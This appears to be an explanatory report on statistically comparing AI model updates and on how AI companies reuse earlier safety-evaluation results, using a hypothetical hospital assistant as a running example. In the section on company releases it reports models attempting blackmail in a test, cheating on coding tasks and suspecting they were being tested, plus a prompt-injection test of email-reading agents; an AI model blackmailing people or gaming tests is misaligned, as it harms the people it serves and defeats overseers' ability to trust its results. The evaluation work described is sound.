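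These limits assume that the questions resemble what patients ask and that each one is a separate trial. Asking 60 questions five times each, or in five different wordings, does not make 300 separate trials, because a model that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives methods for such clustered data. A simpler precaution is to count each group of rewordings as one item.

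### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the new model had failed five of the 60 dosage messages instead of six. The exact *p*-value would be 0.06, and you could truthfully report no significant difference between the models, even though the score had dropped from 100% to 92%. Smaller tests are more likely to give this reassuring result.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets out a better procedure. Before testing, the team declares a *margin*, the largest loss it would accept. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies above minus the margin, the new model is *non-inferior*, meaning it is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. If the interval also lies below plus the margin, the two models are *equivalent*.

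For the hospital's 1,000 messages, the standard error of the difference is √((0.095 − 0.015²) / 1,000), or 0.97 points, where 0.095 is the share of answers that flipped. The interval runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points. With a margin of two points, the new model is non-inferior but not equivalent, because it might be more than two points better. A possible improvement is no reason to reject a model, so non-inferiority is the right standard for most updates.

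The same model is ten points worse on dosage, but it would have passed a single margin for the whole test set. Each requirement therefore needs its own margin and enough test items of its own.

The size of the margin also determines how much a finding of equivalence means. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean. For four of the models, McNemar's test found a difference, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the declared margin of ten. Calling those scores equivalent is reasonable for the study's purpose, but a ten-point margin on doses would be indefensible.

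Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin declared in advance. None came with the individual answers for the relevant tasks, so readers could not check the claims.

### How many items a comparison needs

Singh gives a formula for planning a test:

*n* = *d* × (2.49 / *m*)²

Here *d* is the share of items that flip in either direction and *m* is the margin, both written as decimals. The 2.49 corresponds to a 5% risk of approving a model that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of approving one that is truly no worse. At the hospital's flip rate of 9.5%, a two-point margin requires about 1,470 messages and a one-point margin about 5,870. The hospital's 1,000 messages were enough only because its new model scored higher than the old one.

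By the standard calculation, the formula gives about a 60% chance of showing equivalence in both directions, not the 80% that Singh states. Raising the chance to 80% takes nearly 40% more items. The formula is correct for non-inferiority.

The number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree, which may have little to do with how hard the questions are. For a two-point margin, Singh calculates 749 items for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The easier general-knowledge test MMLU needs 2,164, because compression flipped more of its answers. Fine-tuning may flip more or fewer answers than compression, so the hospital should estimate *d* from a small trial of its own.

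Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items that are unlikely to flip. They cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half and kept most of the flips. This makes sense for detecting a decline in the average, but not for R2, because the clean passes are part of the evidence for R2.

### Flips without an update

A model can give different verdicts when it repeats the same test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Opus 5 answered the same 18 flawed problems twice. The totals were close, with nine correct rejections the first time and eight the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched. Four of the nine correct rejections had become failures, so a careless tester would have reported a negative flip rate of 44% for a model that had not changed.

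On another set of problems in the same retest, 19 of 20 verdicts agreed. Noise therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so the staff have to measure it on their own tests.

The random seed used in training matters too, as Fraser and colleagues found for harmful answers. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same small language model with only the seed changed, 2.3% to 4.2% of all items were negative flips across four tasks, although average scores hardly changed.

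Counting negative flips from single runs also overstates the update's effect, because some of the old model's correct answers were lucky and tend not to repeat. An item with a 50% chance of success will look like a negative flip a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. The staff should run the old model twice and count the items it gets right the first time and wrong the second. Only a count of negative flips well above that number is evidence that the update had an effect.

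### Ten answers to every question

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from noise by asking each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The 2,000 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with seven or eight billion weights, and collected 80,000 answers in total.

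The method adapts the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, Cacioli subtracted the old model's share of correct answers from the new model's and divided the difference by its standard error. A result above 1.96 counted as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

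| Update | Change in score | Reliably improved | Reliably deteriorated | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

Percentages are shares of the full 2,000 questions. The losses were concentrated in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, where more answers got worse than improved. Each model improved in its other three subjects. A law firm that upgraded Qwen because the new version had a higher average score might have got a worse model for its purposes.

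The percentages are unreliable because Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in each comparison. The models got most questions right every time or wrong every time, so the pooled error was small, about 0.06 for each Llama model. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error with ten answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16.

As a result, a shift of two answers in ten counted as reliable. A question whose success rate stayed at 50% would show a shift at least that large about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that using separate errors for different difficulty levels found reliable change in even more questions. Many of the changes are also too large to be noise. Half of the changed Llama questions moved by at least five answers in ten, and half of the changed Qwen questions by at least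 nine.

In a second check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes. The 95th percentile of the shuffled counts was 299, so Qwen's 254 deteriorations were within the range that shuffling produced and its 306 improvements were barely outside it. Labelling each of Qwen's 560 changed questions an improvement or a deterioration by coin toss would give almost exactly the same limit. If the shuffling worked that way, it tested whether the changes went more in one direction than the other, and could not show whether there were more changes than noise would produce.

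The Llama figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 426 changed questions in the full set but 591 in a subset of 952, so at least one of these counts is wrong. The study supports the claim that a small gain can hide large movements in both directions, but the 21% and 28% figures are rough estimates.

Cacioli also compared the index with single runs of the Llama models at temperature zero. The single runs showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index marked as changed. Of the 329 flips they did show, 83 (25%) were on questions that the index marked as unchanged. Some of the changes marked by the index are probably noise, so the single runs may have missed less than 42% of the real changes. They would still miss a fall in a question's success rate from 95% to 60% if the most likely answer stayed the same.

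### Predicting which answers will flip

If a test has known answers, the staff can count the flips. Predicting flips would help with the thousands of old messages that no clinician has marked, by showing which ones to read first.

Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could do this. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer, while others compared the two models, such as how far the probability the new model gave to the old model's answer fell below the old model's own. They measured how much each signal improved on predictions from the new model's confidence alone.

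The best signal depended on the task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

The programming results are the least certain because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on one test and 17 to 40 on the other. With so few, a handful of answers could change the ranking of the signals.

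Predictions were also much weaker without knowing the correct answers, which is when the hospital would want them. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when the researchers included only questions the old model had got right. Without that filter, which requires knowing the correct answers, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. The hospital could use such a signal to decide what to read first, but a low risk score would not show that an answer was safe.

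Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model:

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The old model fixed some flips but also replaced correct new answers with wrong ones. Only the Gemma case had a clear net gain, of about three programming problems. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse. Another problem for the hospital is that the old model would give the old doses.

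### Training the new model to keep old answers

Several methods try to prevent negative flips during training. Most of the evidence predates 2025 and comes from models far weaker than current ones, so it shows what has worked before but not how much these methods would help today. Unless noted, the rates below are shares of all items.

**Distillation from the old model.** Xie and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the new model's predictions towards the old model's on training examples that only the old model got right. On seven language tasks, this cut negative flips by an average of 31% when the new model had the same design as the old one, and by 36% when it was larger. Two of the seven tasks got slightly worse in the same-design case. A majority vote of five new models cut flips by 56% in the same-design case and 21% in the larger-model case, but running five models takes five times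 as much compute.

In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) mixed the old and new models' weights after training. Each mixed weight is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the new one, so raising α brings the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Compared with ordinary retraining, the method reduced negative flips on a set of banking queries from 3.0% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.5%. In one of six settings, it did not reduce negative flips.

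This method would suit the hospital, which starts fine-tuning from the current checkpoint, as the method requires. Staff could try several values of α without retraining, but each value produces a new checkpoint that needs its own tests. Schumann and colleagues tested the method only on sorting text into categories.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a developer replaces the base model and a customer repeats the fine-tuning. It describes a compatibility adapter, an add-on trained to reduce the differences that matter to the customer. When the adapter already predicts the right words, it learns from the new fine-tuned model, and otherwise it learns from the old one. In a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips on a sentence-completion test from 10.3% to 6.1%.

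The gains were small when the new model was much better than the old. Flips rose by 8% in one such update, and accuracy in mathematics fell by three points in another. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, as a new base model may well do.

**Constraints during preference training.** FlipGuard, a method from Zhu and colleagues, applies to training guided by human preferences. It counts a negative flip whenever a judge rates the new answer worse than the old one, so its rates are not comparable with those above. During training, it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour only on examples where quality appears to have dropped. In the best case, on summaries judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the share of worse answers fell from 48% to 23%. In another case it fell only from 32% to 28%, and the share of answers the judge preferred to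 the old ones also fell, from 50% to 44%. Reasoning scores on a general test declined as well.

Newer work continues the approach but hasn't yet shown whether it would help a hospital's language model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer flips with equal or better accuracy, but only for image classification. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits negative flips when developers give a finished model the option to decline questions it can't answer. The method doesn't change the answering model, and it sets the threshold for declining by how many correct answers are lost. The hospital could try something similar by passing dosage questions the model is uncertain about to a pharmacist.

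All methods that keep a new model close to its predecessor put R1 at risk, because they can preserve outdated doses as easily as correct ones. The staff should apply them only to examples whose correct answer has not changed.

### Choosing the sample size and repeats

The staff can set the size of each test as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the highest acceptable failure rate, *f*, or the largest acceptable loss compared with the old model, *m*.
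2. If the requirement limits failures, use at least 3 / *f* different inputs and require that none fail. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4.7 / *f*.
3. If the requirement is about not getting worse, run both models on about 200 inputs to estimate the share that flip, *d*. Then use *d* × (2.49 / *m*)² inputs.
4. Run the old model twice on a sample of the inputs. If nearly all the verdicts agree, one answer per input is enough for a first comparison. If they don't, collect at least three.
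5. Repeat important flips more often. Telling a 90% success rate from a 50% one takes about 20 answers from each model.

When the testing budget is limited, trying new inputs is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. The exception is when a dangerous failure occurs only some of the time. If the assistant misses a particular emergency once in ten attempts, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 29 runs have a 95% chance.

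For the four requirements that depend on the hospital's model, the rule gives these numbers:

| Requirement | Claim | Different inputs | Answers per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, dosage | At least 98% of answers match the list | 150 with no failures, or 400 with at most 3 | 3, all of which must match |
| R2, emergencies | Fewer than 1% of referrals missed | 300 with no misses | 1, or 29 for borderline symptoms |
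| R4, weapons | Fewer than 1% of requests get help | 300 with no failures | 10, since a user can keep trying |
| R5, plain language | Mean score no more than 0.1 lower | About 400 | 1 |

The figure for R5 replaces √*d* in the formula with the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores, assumed here to be 0.8. The row for R1 is stricter than the hospital's current pass mark. The new model's 394 matches out of 400 exceed 98% but are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

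R2 takes the most time to strengthen. At two minutes an answer, a nurse needs ten hours to review 300 emergencies, and would need a hundred hours to review the 3,000 required to support a limit of 0.1%. If the hospital can't spare that time, it should record the 1% limit next to the perfect score.

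## When AI companies reuse earlier evaluation results

Some of the tests that AI companies run take outside experts or human volunteers far longer than the hospital's tests take its nurses, and a company may update a model several times in a few months. Companies therefore leave some tests out and let a result from an earlier model or checkpoint support the claim about the new one. How good this carried-over evidence is depends on why the company didn't repeat the test. The published reasons are mostly of these kinds:

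- The missing result could not change the conclusion.
- The company tested a checkpoint that is nearly the released one.
- The new model is no more capable than one the company has already assessed.
- The model has changed too little since its last full assessment.
- The company will apply the stricter safeguards whatever the result.

A company can sometimes prove that a missing evaluation result would not matter. But a claim that two models are alike is a prediction about how they behave, and it may be wrong.

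### Four gaps in one update

In August 2026, OpenAI brought new versions of two GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Luna. In its July system card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI had rated both models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It treated them as "High" in biology and chemistry and in hacking, but below High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. A model at the next level, "Critical", could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human help.

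The August models kept the July ratings, but OpenAI did not repeat all the tests.

| Missing result | Stated reason | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| One of three Critical biology tests, for both models | The other two had already settled the majority rule | Deduction |
| The other two Critical biology tests, for Luna | None | Apparently a bet that Luna is no more capable than Sol |
| Hacking tests on the released models | OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and added no new training designed to improve hacking | Bet that the remaining training changed little |
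| Self-improvement tests, for both models | Sol performed much like the July version on several intelligence tests | Bet that general ability predicts this one |

### When the missing result could not matter

The skipped biology test concerns adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The model must predict how well the virus would package its contents if its protein shell were altered. In one of the other two tests, the model must pick the only one of five similar protein designs that binds to its target. In the other, it designs DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, and its designs are compared with those of a free program called Ledidi.

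OpenAI reports that Sol scored 5.27% on the protein test (threshold 30%) and beat Ledidi 12.55% of the time (threshold 90%). Under the company's majority rule, at least two of the three results would have to exceed their thresholds to indicate a Critical model. These two did not, so the third result, from the AAV test, could not have changed the conclusion.

This conclusion follows from the rule and the two scores, whatever the AAV score would have been. It could still be wrong if the rule is poor or if the two scores understate what Sol can do. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability, but the gaps here are wide enough that this is a small concern.

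The omission also affects later comparisons, because a result that is irrelevant to today's decision can still be a useful baseline at the next update. AAV was the test on which the July version of Sol had come closest to a Critical threshold, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an appendix listing four Critical biology tests for the next generation of models. AAV is the only one of August's three tests on that list, and the August version of Sol has scores only on the other two.

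The deduction also depends on how the company treats ties. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each exceeded the threshold on two of the four High biology tests, which is not a majority, but OpenAI treated both as High. If two out of four were also enough at the Critical level, two low scores would no longer rule that level out. Anyone using this kind of reasoning should write down the rule, including how it handles ties, before seeing any results.

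The hospital could use the same logic on R1, its dosage requirement. To pass, a checkpoint must answer at least 98% of 400 questions correctly, so it fails once it gets nine wrong. Staff could save time by stopping the test there, but they would not learn which other doses the checkpoint gets wrong.

### When the tested checkpoint is nearly the released one

OpenAI's assurance about its near-final checkpoints covers only the intended effects of the later training. Research on fine-tuning shows that training can also change abilities it wasn't meant to change.

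OpenAI had used similar reasoning in its system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024. The company reported that outside testers and its own severe-risk evaluators had worked with a near-final checkpoint. It judged that their results applied to the released model because the later changes were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. That is a reasonable assumption, but a model that follows instructions better might also complete more of a long hacking task.

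The risk of reusing earlier results depends on the conclusion they support. The near-final Sol scored 97.06% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text. A few points either way would not have changed its High rating. Reuse is riskier for the claim that Sol was below Critical, because a small rise in ability could change that conclusion.

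Later results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was well below the Critical level in hacking. According to OpenAI, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets in a test called Sandbox Bench, while GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach that level, succeeded on 10. A little extra training is unlikely to have closed that gap.

Anthropic made a similar assumption a year earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 as an update to Claude Opus 4. The blackmail test in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) used in-training models "extremely similar, but not identical, to the released models". Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and both attempted blackmail at rates it considered worrying.

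Reusing a worrying result like this one is safer than reusing a reassuring one. If the released Opus 4.1 was less prone to blackmail than the checkpoint, relying on the checkpoint's result made Anthropic too cautious. The company would have had a much stronger reason to repeat the test on the released model if the checkpoint had never attempted blackmail.

A developer can check whether earlier results are likely to still apply by running a short test on both checkpoints and counting how many answers change. If answers change no more often between the two checkpoints than between two runs of the same one, the case for reusing results from the longer tests is much stronger.

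### When the new model is no more capable than an assessed one

OpenAI's reason for skipping the self-improvement tests holds only if Sol's general ability matches that of the July version and its skill at AI research tracks its general ability. OpenAI doesn't name the "several intelligence evaluations" it used to compare general ability or give their scores, and it mentions only Sol, although it draws the same conclusion about Luna.

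Other results in the card give some support for the first step. On the two Critical biology tests that OpenAI did run, the August version of Sol did slightly worse than the July version, scoring 5.27% against 7.6% for the proteins and 12.55% against 13.7% for the DNA designs.

The second step is weaker, because models that a developer calls comparable can differ considerably on a particular skill. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Sol as comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in software that runs web pages, GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, they scored 22.1% and 30.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol got its higher scores by producing more text. Calling the models comparable did no harm here because the newer one was weaker, but if it had scored eight to 13 points higher instead,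 the difference could matter near a threshold.

#### Smaller models in the same family

A developer may also reason that if the large model is below a threshold, the small one must be too. OpenAI explicitly made this argument for GPT-6 Luna, skipping the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High biology tests. This is a better argument than a general claim of similarity because OpenAI named the *reference model* (the earlier, fully assessed one), the tests and the condition.

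The August version of Luna would not have met this condition if Sol had been the reference model. OpenAI reports that Luna scored 82.97%, higher than Sol, on questions about practical laboratory know-how when refusals were counted as correct. The company still concluded that neither model was Critical, and it published Critical biology scores only for Sol.

Even a model that is weaker overall can come out ahead on a particular test. These are the Critical biology results that OpenAI published in September:

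| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 or less | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, but Astra came first on only one of these tests. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, and two of Astra's scores come from a version that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Predictions of each model's rank based on its general ability would often have been wrong. The rating, however, depends on the prediction that a weaker model stays below the thresholds. That held in every case, though with less room for error on AAV than on the other tests.

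This reasoning applies to a model's capabilities but not to how reliably it refuses, which can be worse in small models. For the August release, OpenAI tested both Luna and Sol for this. Luna responded safely to 93.7% of the most serious biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Sol. On hacking requests taken from real use, the figures were 97.4% and 99.9%. Similarly, if the hospital replaced its assistant with a smaller one, it could not use the new model's lower capability to argue that it would miss no more emergencies. EU rules set a broader criterion, which is whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than its reference model.

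#### The same weights with more computation

Companies may also reuse results when only the way a model is run has changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more parallel computation. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's.

The objection to using GPT-5.5's results for GPT-5.5 Pro is that extra computation is meant to improve a model's performance, so the ordinary model's score on a dangerous task is closer to a minimum for Pro than a maximum. The August card allows a small check of this. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 beat Ledidi at DNA design 13.82% of the time and GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5% of the time. On the protein test, they scored 0.4% and 0.0%. Both DNA design scores are far below the 90% threshold, so the difference between them hardly matters. If GPT-5.5 had scored 88%,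 its result would have been a poor substitute for testing Pro, because a similar gain could have put Pro over the threshold.

### What OpenAI found when it did repeat tests

GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and OpenAI compared the two on many safety tests. Four of them cover self-harm. The scores are the share of answers that did not break the company's safety policies:

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
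|---|---|---|
| Difficult text conversations, last answer only | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Requests that combine text and images | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Difficult cases involving users under 18 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Long conversations with simulated users, every answer | 0.967 | 0.901 |

In the last row, the share of answers that broke the policies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. The simulated user in this test reacts to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI found no significant difference on the other three tests. A company that had repeated only those three and carried over the June result of 0.967 for the fourth would have had good reason to think the two models alike, and would have missed the regression. The case shows that two models can have similar results on several tests of a subject and different results on another. It doesn't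 show that small updates are equally risky, because Sol was a bigger change from GPT-5.5 Instant than from its own July version.

The result also depends on the choice of reference model. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.852 on the same test after its May update, so Sol would have looked like an improvement over that version.

However, when OpenAI tried the new model online with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company released the model and said it would continue monitoring and investigate the conflicting results.

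Both findings could be correct. The test is deliberately difficult and its simulated users are adversarial, so such conversations are much rarer in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 came from a conversation like those in the test, a rise of 6.6 percentage points among those answers would add about seven bad answers in every 100,000, which an online trial could easily miss. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial. The online result is therefore reassuring about typical conversations but only weak evidence about the people most at risk.

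Sol's scores also fell significantly for two other kinds of disallowed content, from 0.970 to 0.914 for sexual content and from 0.827 to 0.765 for gore. For sexual content, OpenAI relies on a filter outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users.

### When change stays below a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 under a numerical rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, then required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Anthropic gives two ways to meet that standard:

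- The model performs on automated tests in risky areas as if it had at least four times the *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements have accumulated.

Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 met neither the effective compute condition nor the time condition, so the policy required no new tests. The company had assessed Opus 4 about three months earlier. Outsiders can check the timing but not the effective compute, because Anthropic did not publish an estimate of it.

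The company ran a reduced set of tests anyway. It used automated ones for catastrophic risks and held no new trials of whether the model helps people do dangerous work. It also arranged no new testing by government partners before release and wrote that their assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant". These are some of the results:

| Measure | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that break the rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
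| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Difficult software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology score | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In 1,160 simulated conversations, mostly about extreme situations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also showed slightly more signs of suspecting it was being tested. Anthropic thought the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat on coding tasks in real use. Overall, these results support the description of Opus 4.1 as a small step from Opus 4.

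However, small gains can add up over several releases. Anthropic's threshold on the software problems was 50%, or 21 problems. Opus 4.1 solved 1.8 more problems than Opus 4, and two more gains of that size would take a later model past the threshold. The rule accounted for this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, rather than the last one released.

Retesting also exposed mistakes in the earlier results. In one test, Anthropic gave the models impossible coding tasks and told them not to cheat. It had originally reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, but the correct figure was 19%, close to the 18% for Opus 4.1. Without the optional rerun, the wrong figure might have been used as evidence about both models. The company also corrected two scores from a biology test.

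A more basic limit is that the threshold measures only capability and elapsed effort. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable. A rule like Anthropic's could excuse the hospital from repeating tests of what the assistant can do, but not its tests of emergency referrals.

### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the numerical rule is gone. The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of its models together. Section 3.1 sets the timing:

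- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and not with each new model. It covers every model on public release at a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some internal models.
- When Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.
- It does the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. This applies to the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting, and to the risks of automated research.

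Anthropic therefore doesn't have to update the last Risk Report just because it has a new model. It can put the separate analysis in a system card, and it decides what counts as "significantly".

The new rule treats gradual change differently. If a model had six updates in a row, each equivalent to 30% more effective compute, they would compound to 3.7 times the starting point after five updates and 4.8 times after six. Under the old rule, the sixth update would have required a comprehensive assessment. Under the new one, a system card for each update can count as a public analysis. Each model would then be only 30% ahead of the last, so Anthropic might never judge the step significant. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it must cover all the released models within six months.

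A Risk Report includes test results for each model it covers, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group and to justify the grouping. Under the new policy, carried-over evidence is most likely to enter through these group analyses. Readers should check the justification, because a result from one model may be used as evidence about the others in its group.

### When the stricter safeguards apply anyway

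If a company will apply stronger safeguards to a model regardless, that decision no longer depends on tests of whether the model needs them. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 with its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of security measures and limits on misuse that it had already adopted for Opus 4 as a precaution. It could therefore concentrate on whether the new model needed the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic reports that results on most of the short biology tasks were still below the level of concern.

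Similarly, the August version of Luna scored below the High threshold on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites. OpenAI still treated it as High in hacking, so a higher score would not have changed that rating.

The reasoning is sound for choosing between two levels of safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work on the new model. OpenAI relies partly on the model's own training to refuse, which can change with every update, so it had to rerun its tests on the August version of Sol. Compared with the July version, the share of safe responses fell from 99.8% to 98.2% on artificial hacking requests and rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on requests from real use.

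Suppose the hospital decided that a pharmacist would check every dosage answer before a patient saw it. The hospital would no longer need R1's score to decide whether to have a pharmacist, but it would still need the score to estimate how many errors the pharmacist would have to catch. With 1,000 answers a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 10 wrong doses a day, and a rate of 3% would mean 30.

### Reuse in the GPT-6 releases

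In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published safety documents for GPT-6 models more than once every two weeks on average. After the Astra card of September 3, it added appendices for Sol and Luna on September 22 and for agents called dots on September 29. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on October 7, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's page of recent safety documents, lists another update to Luna on October 29. OpenAI then published *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on October 30 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

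An addendum normally builds on an earlier card. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, it described the safety measures as largely the same and published new baseline safety scores. This makes sense because a description of the safeguards can stay accurate after an update, but the scores need to be measured again.

The appendix on dots shows how to reuse results well. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, so the weights had not changed. But they work for long periods without supervision, read incoming email and act on it. OpenAI carried over Astra's results for the model itself and ran new tests on what was different:

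- In 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.
- In another test, a dot worked through a series of tasks whose limits kept changing. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for problems such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, it flagged 19.7%. None of the violations were severe.

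The second test revealed a weakness that grows as the work gets longer, which no test of Astra on single tasks would have shown. Identical weights are therefore a good reason to reuse results about the model, but not about the product around it.

A heading for a test doesn't prove that OpenAI ran it. The August card has headings for the AAV test and for self-improvement, and under both OpenAI explains that it did not run the test. Among the newer releases, the GPT-6.2 card has sections on biology, hacking and self-improvement, and the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum has one for each of the four Critical biology tests. Readers should check the wording under each heading before they count a test as repeated.

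### Is the saving worth it?

The best argument for reuse is that testing too often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, still available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted finishing one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic adds in the policy's change log that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

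The concern about quality is real, although a sceptic could reply that the company missed a deadline and then relaxed it. In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One careful assessment may well be more useful than two rushed ones, because a rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the error persists if later updates rely on the score.

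Reusing earlier results also helps when it frees effort for testing new risks. The dots evaluations needed new simulated inboxes and new kinds of attack, and OpenAI could concentrate on these because it already had results for Astra.

These arguments are much stronger for trials with volunteers and months of expert probing, which are expensive to repeat, than for many automated tests. Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 that its policy did not require, and in doing so found errors in its published figures. When OpenAI explained the gaps in its August testing, it argued that the AAV test was unnecessary and that Sol's general ability had hardly changed, but it did not mention cost.

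Critics complain that outsiders can't follow the reasoning from result to decision. *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, a review of the July card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), calls the card a light read by his standards and says that OpenAI's cards lack a lot of what Anthropic's contain. The August update gives the complaint some support. It omits the names and scores of the intelligence tests, which readers would need to check the self-improvement decision, and the size of the trial, which they would need to weigh the online evidence on self-harm. Anthropic's cards have gaps too, such as the missing estimate of effective compute for Opus 4.1.

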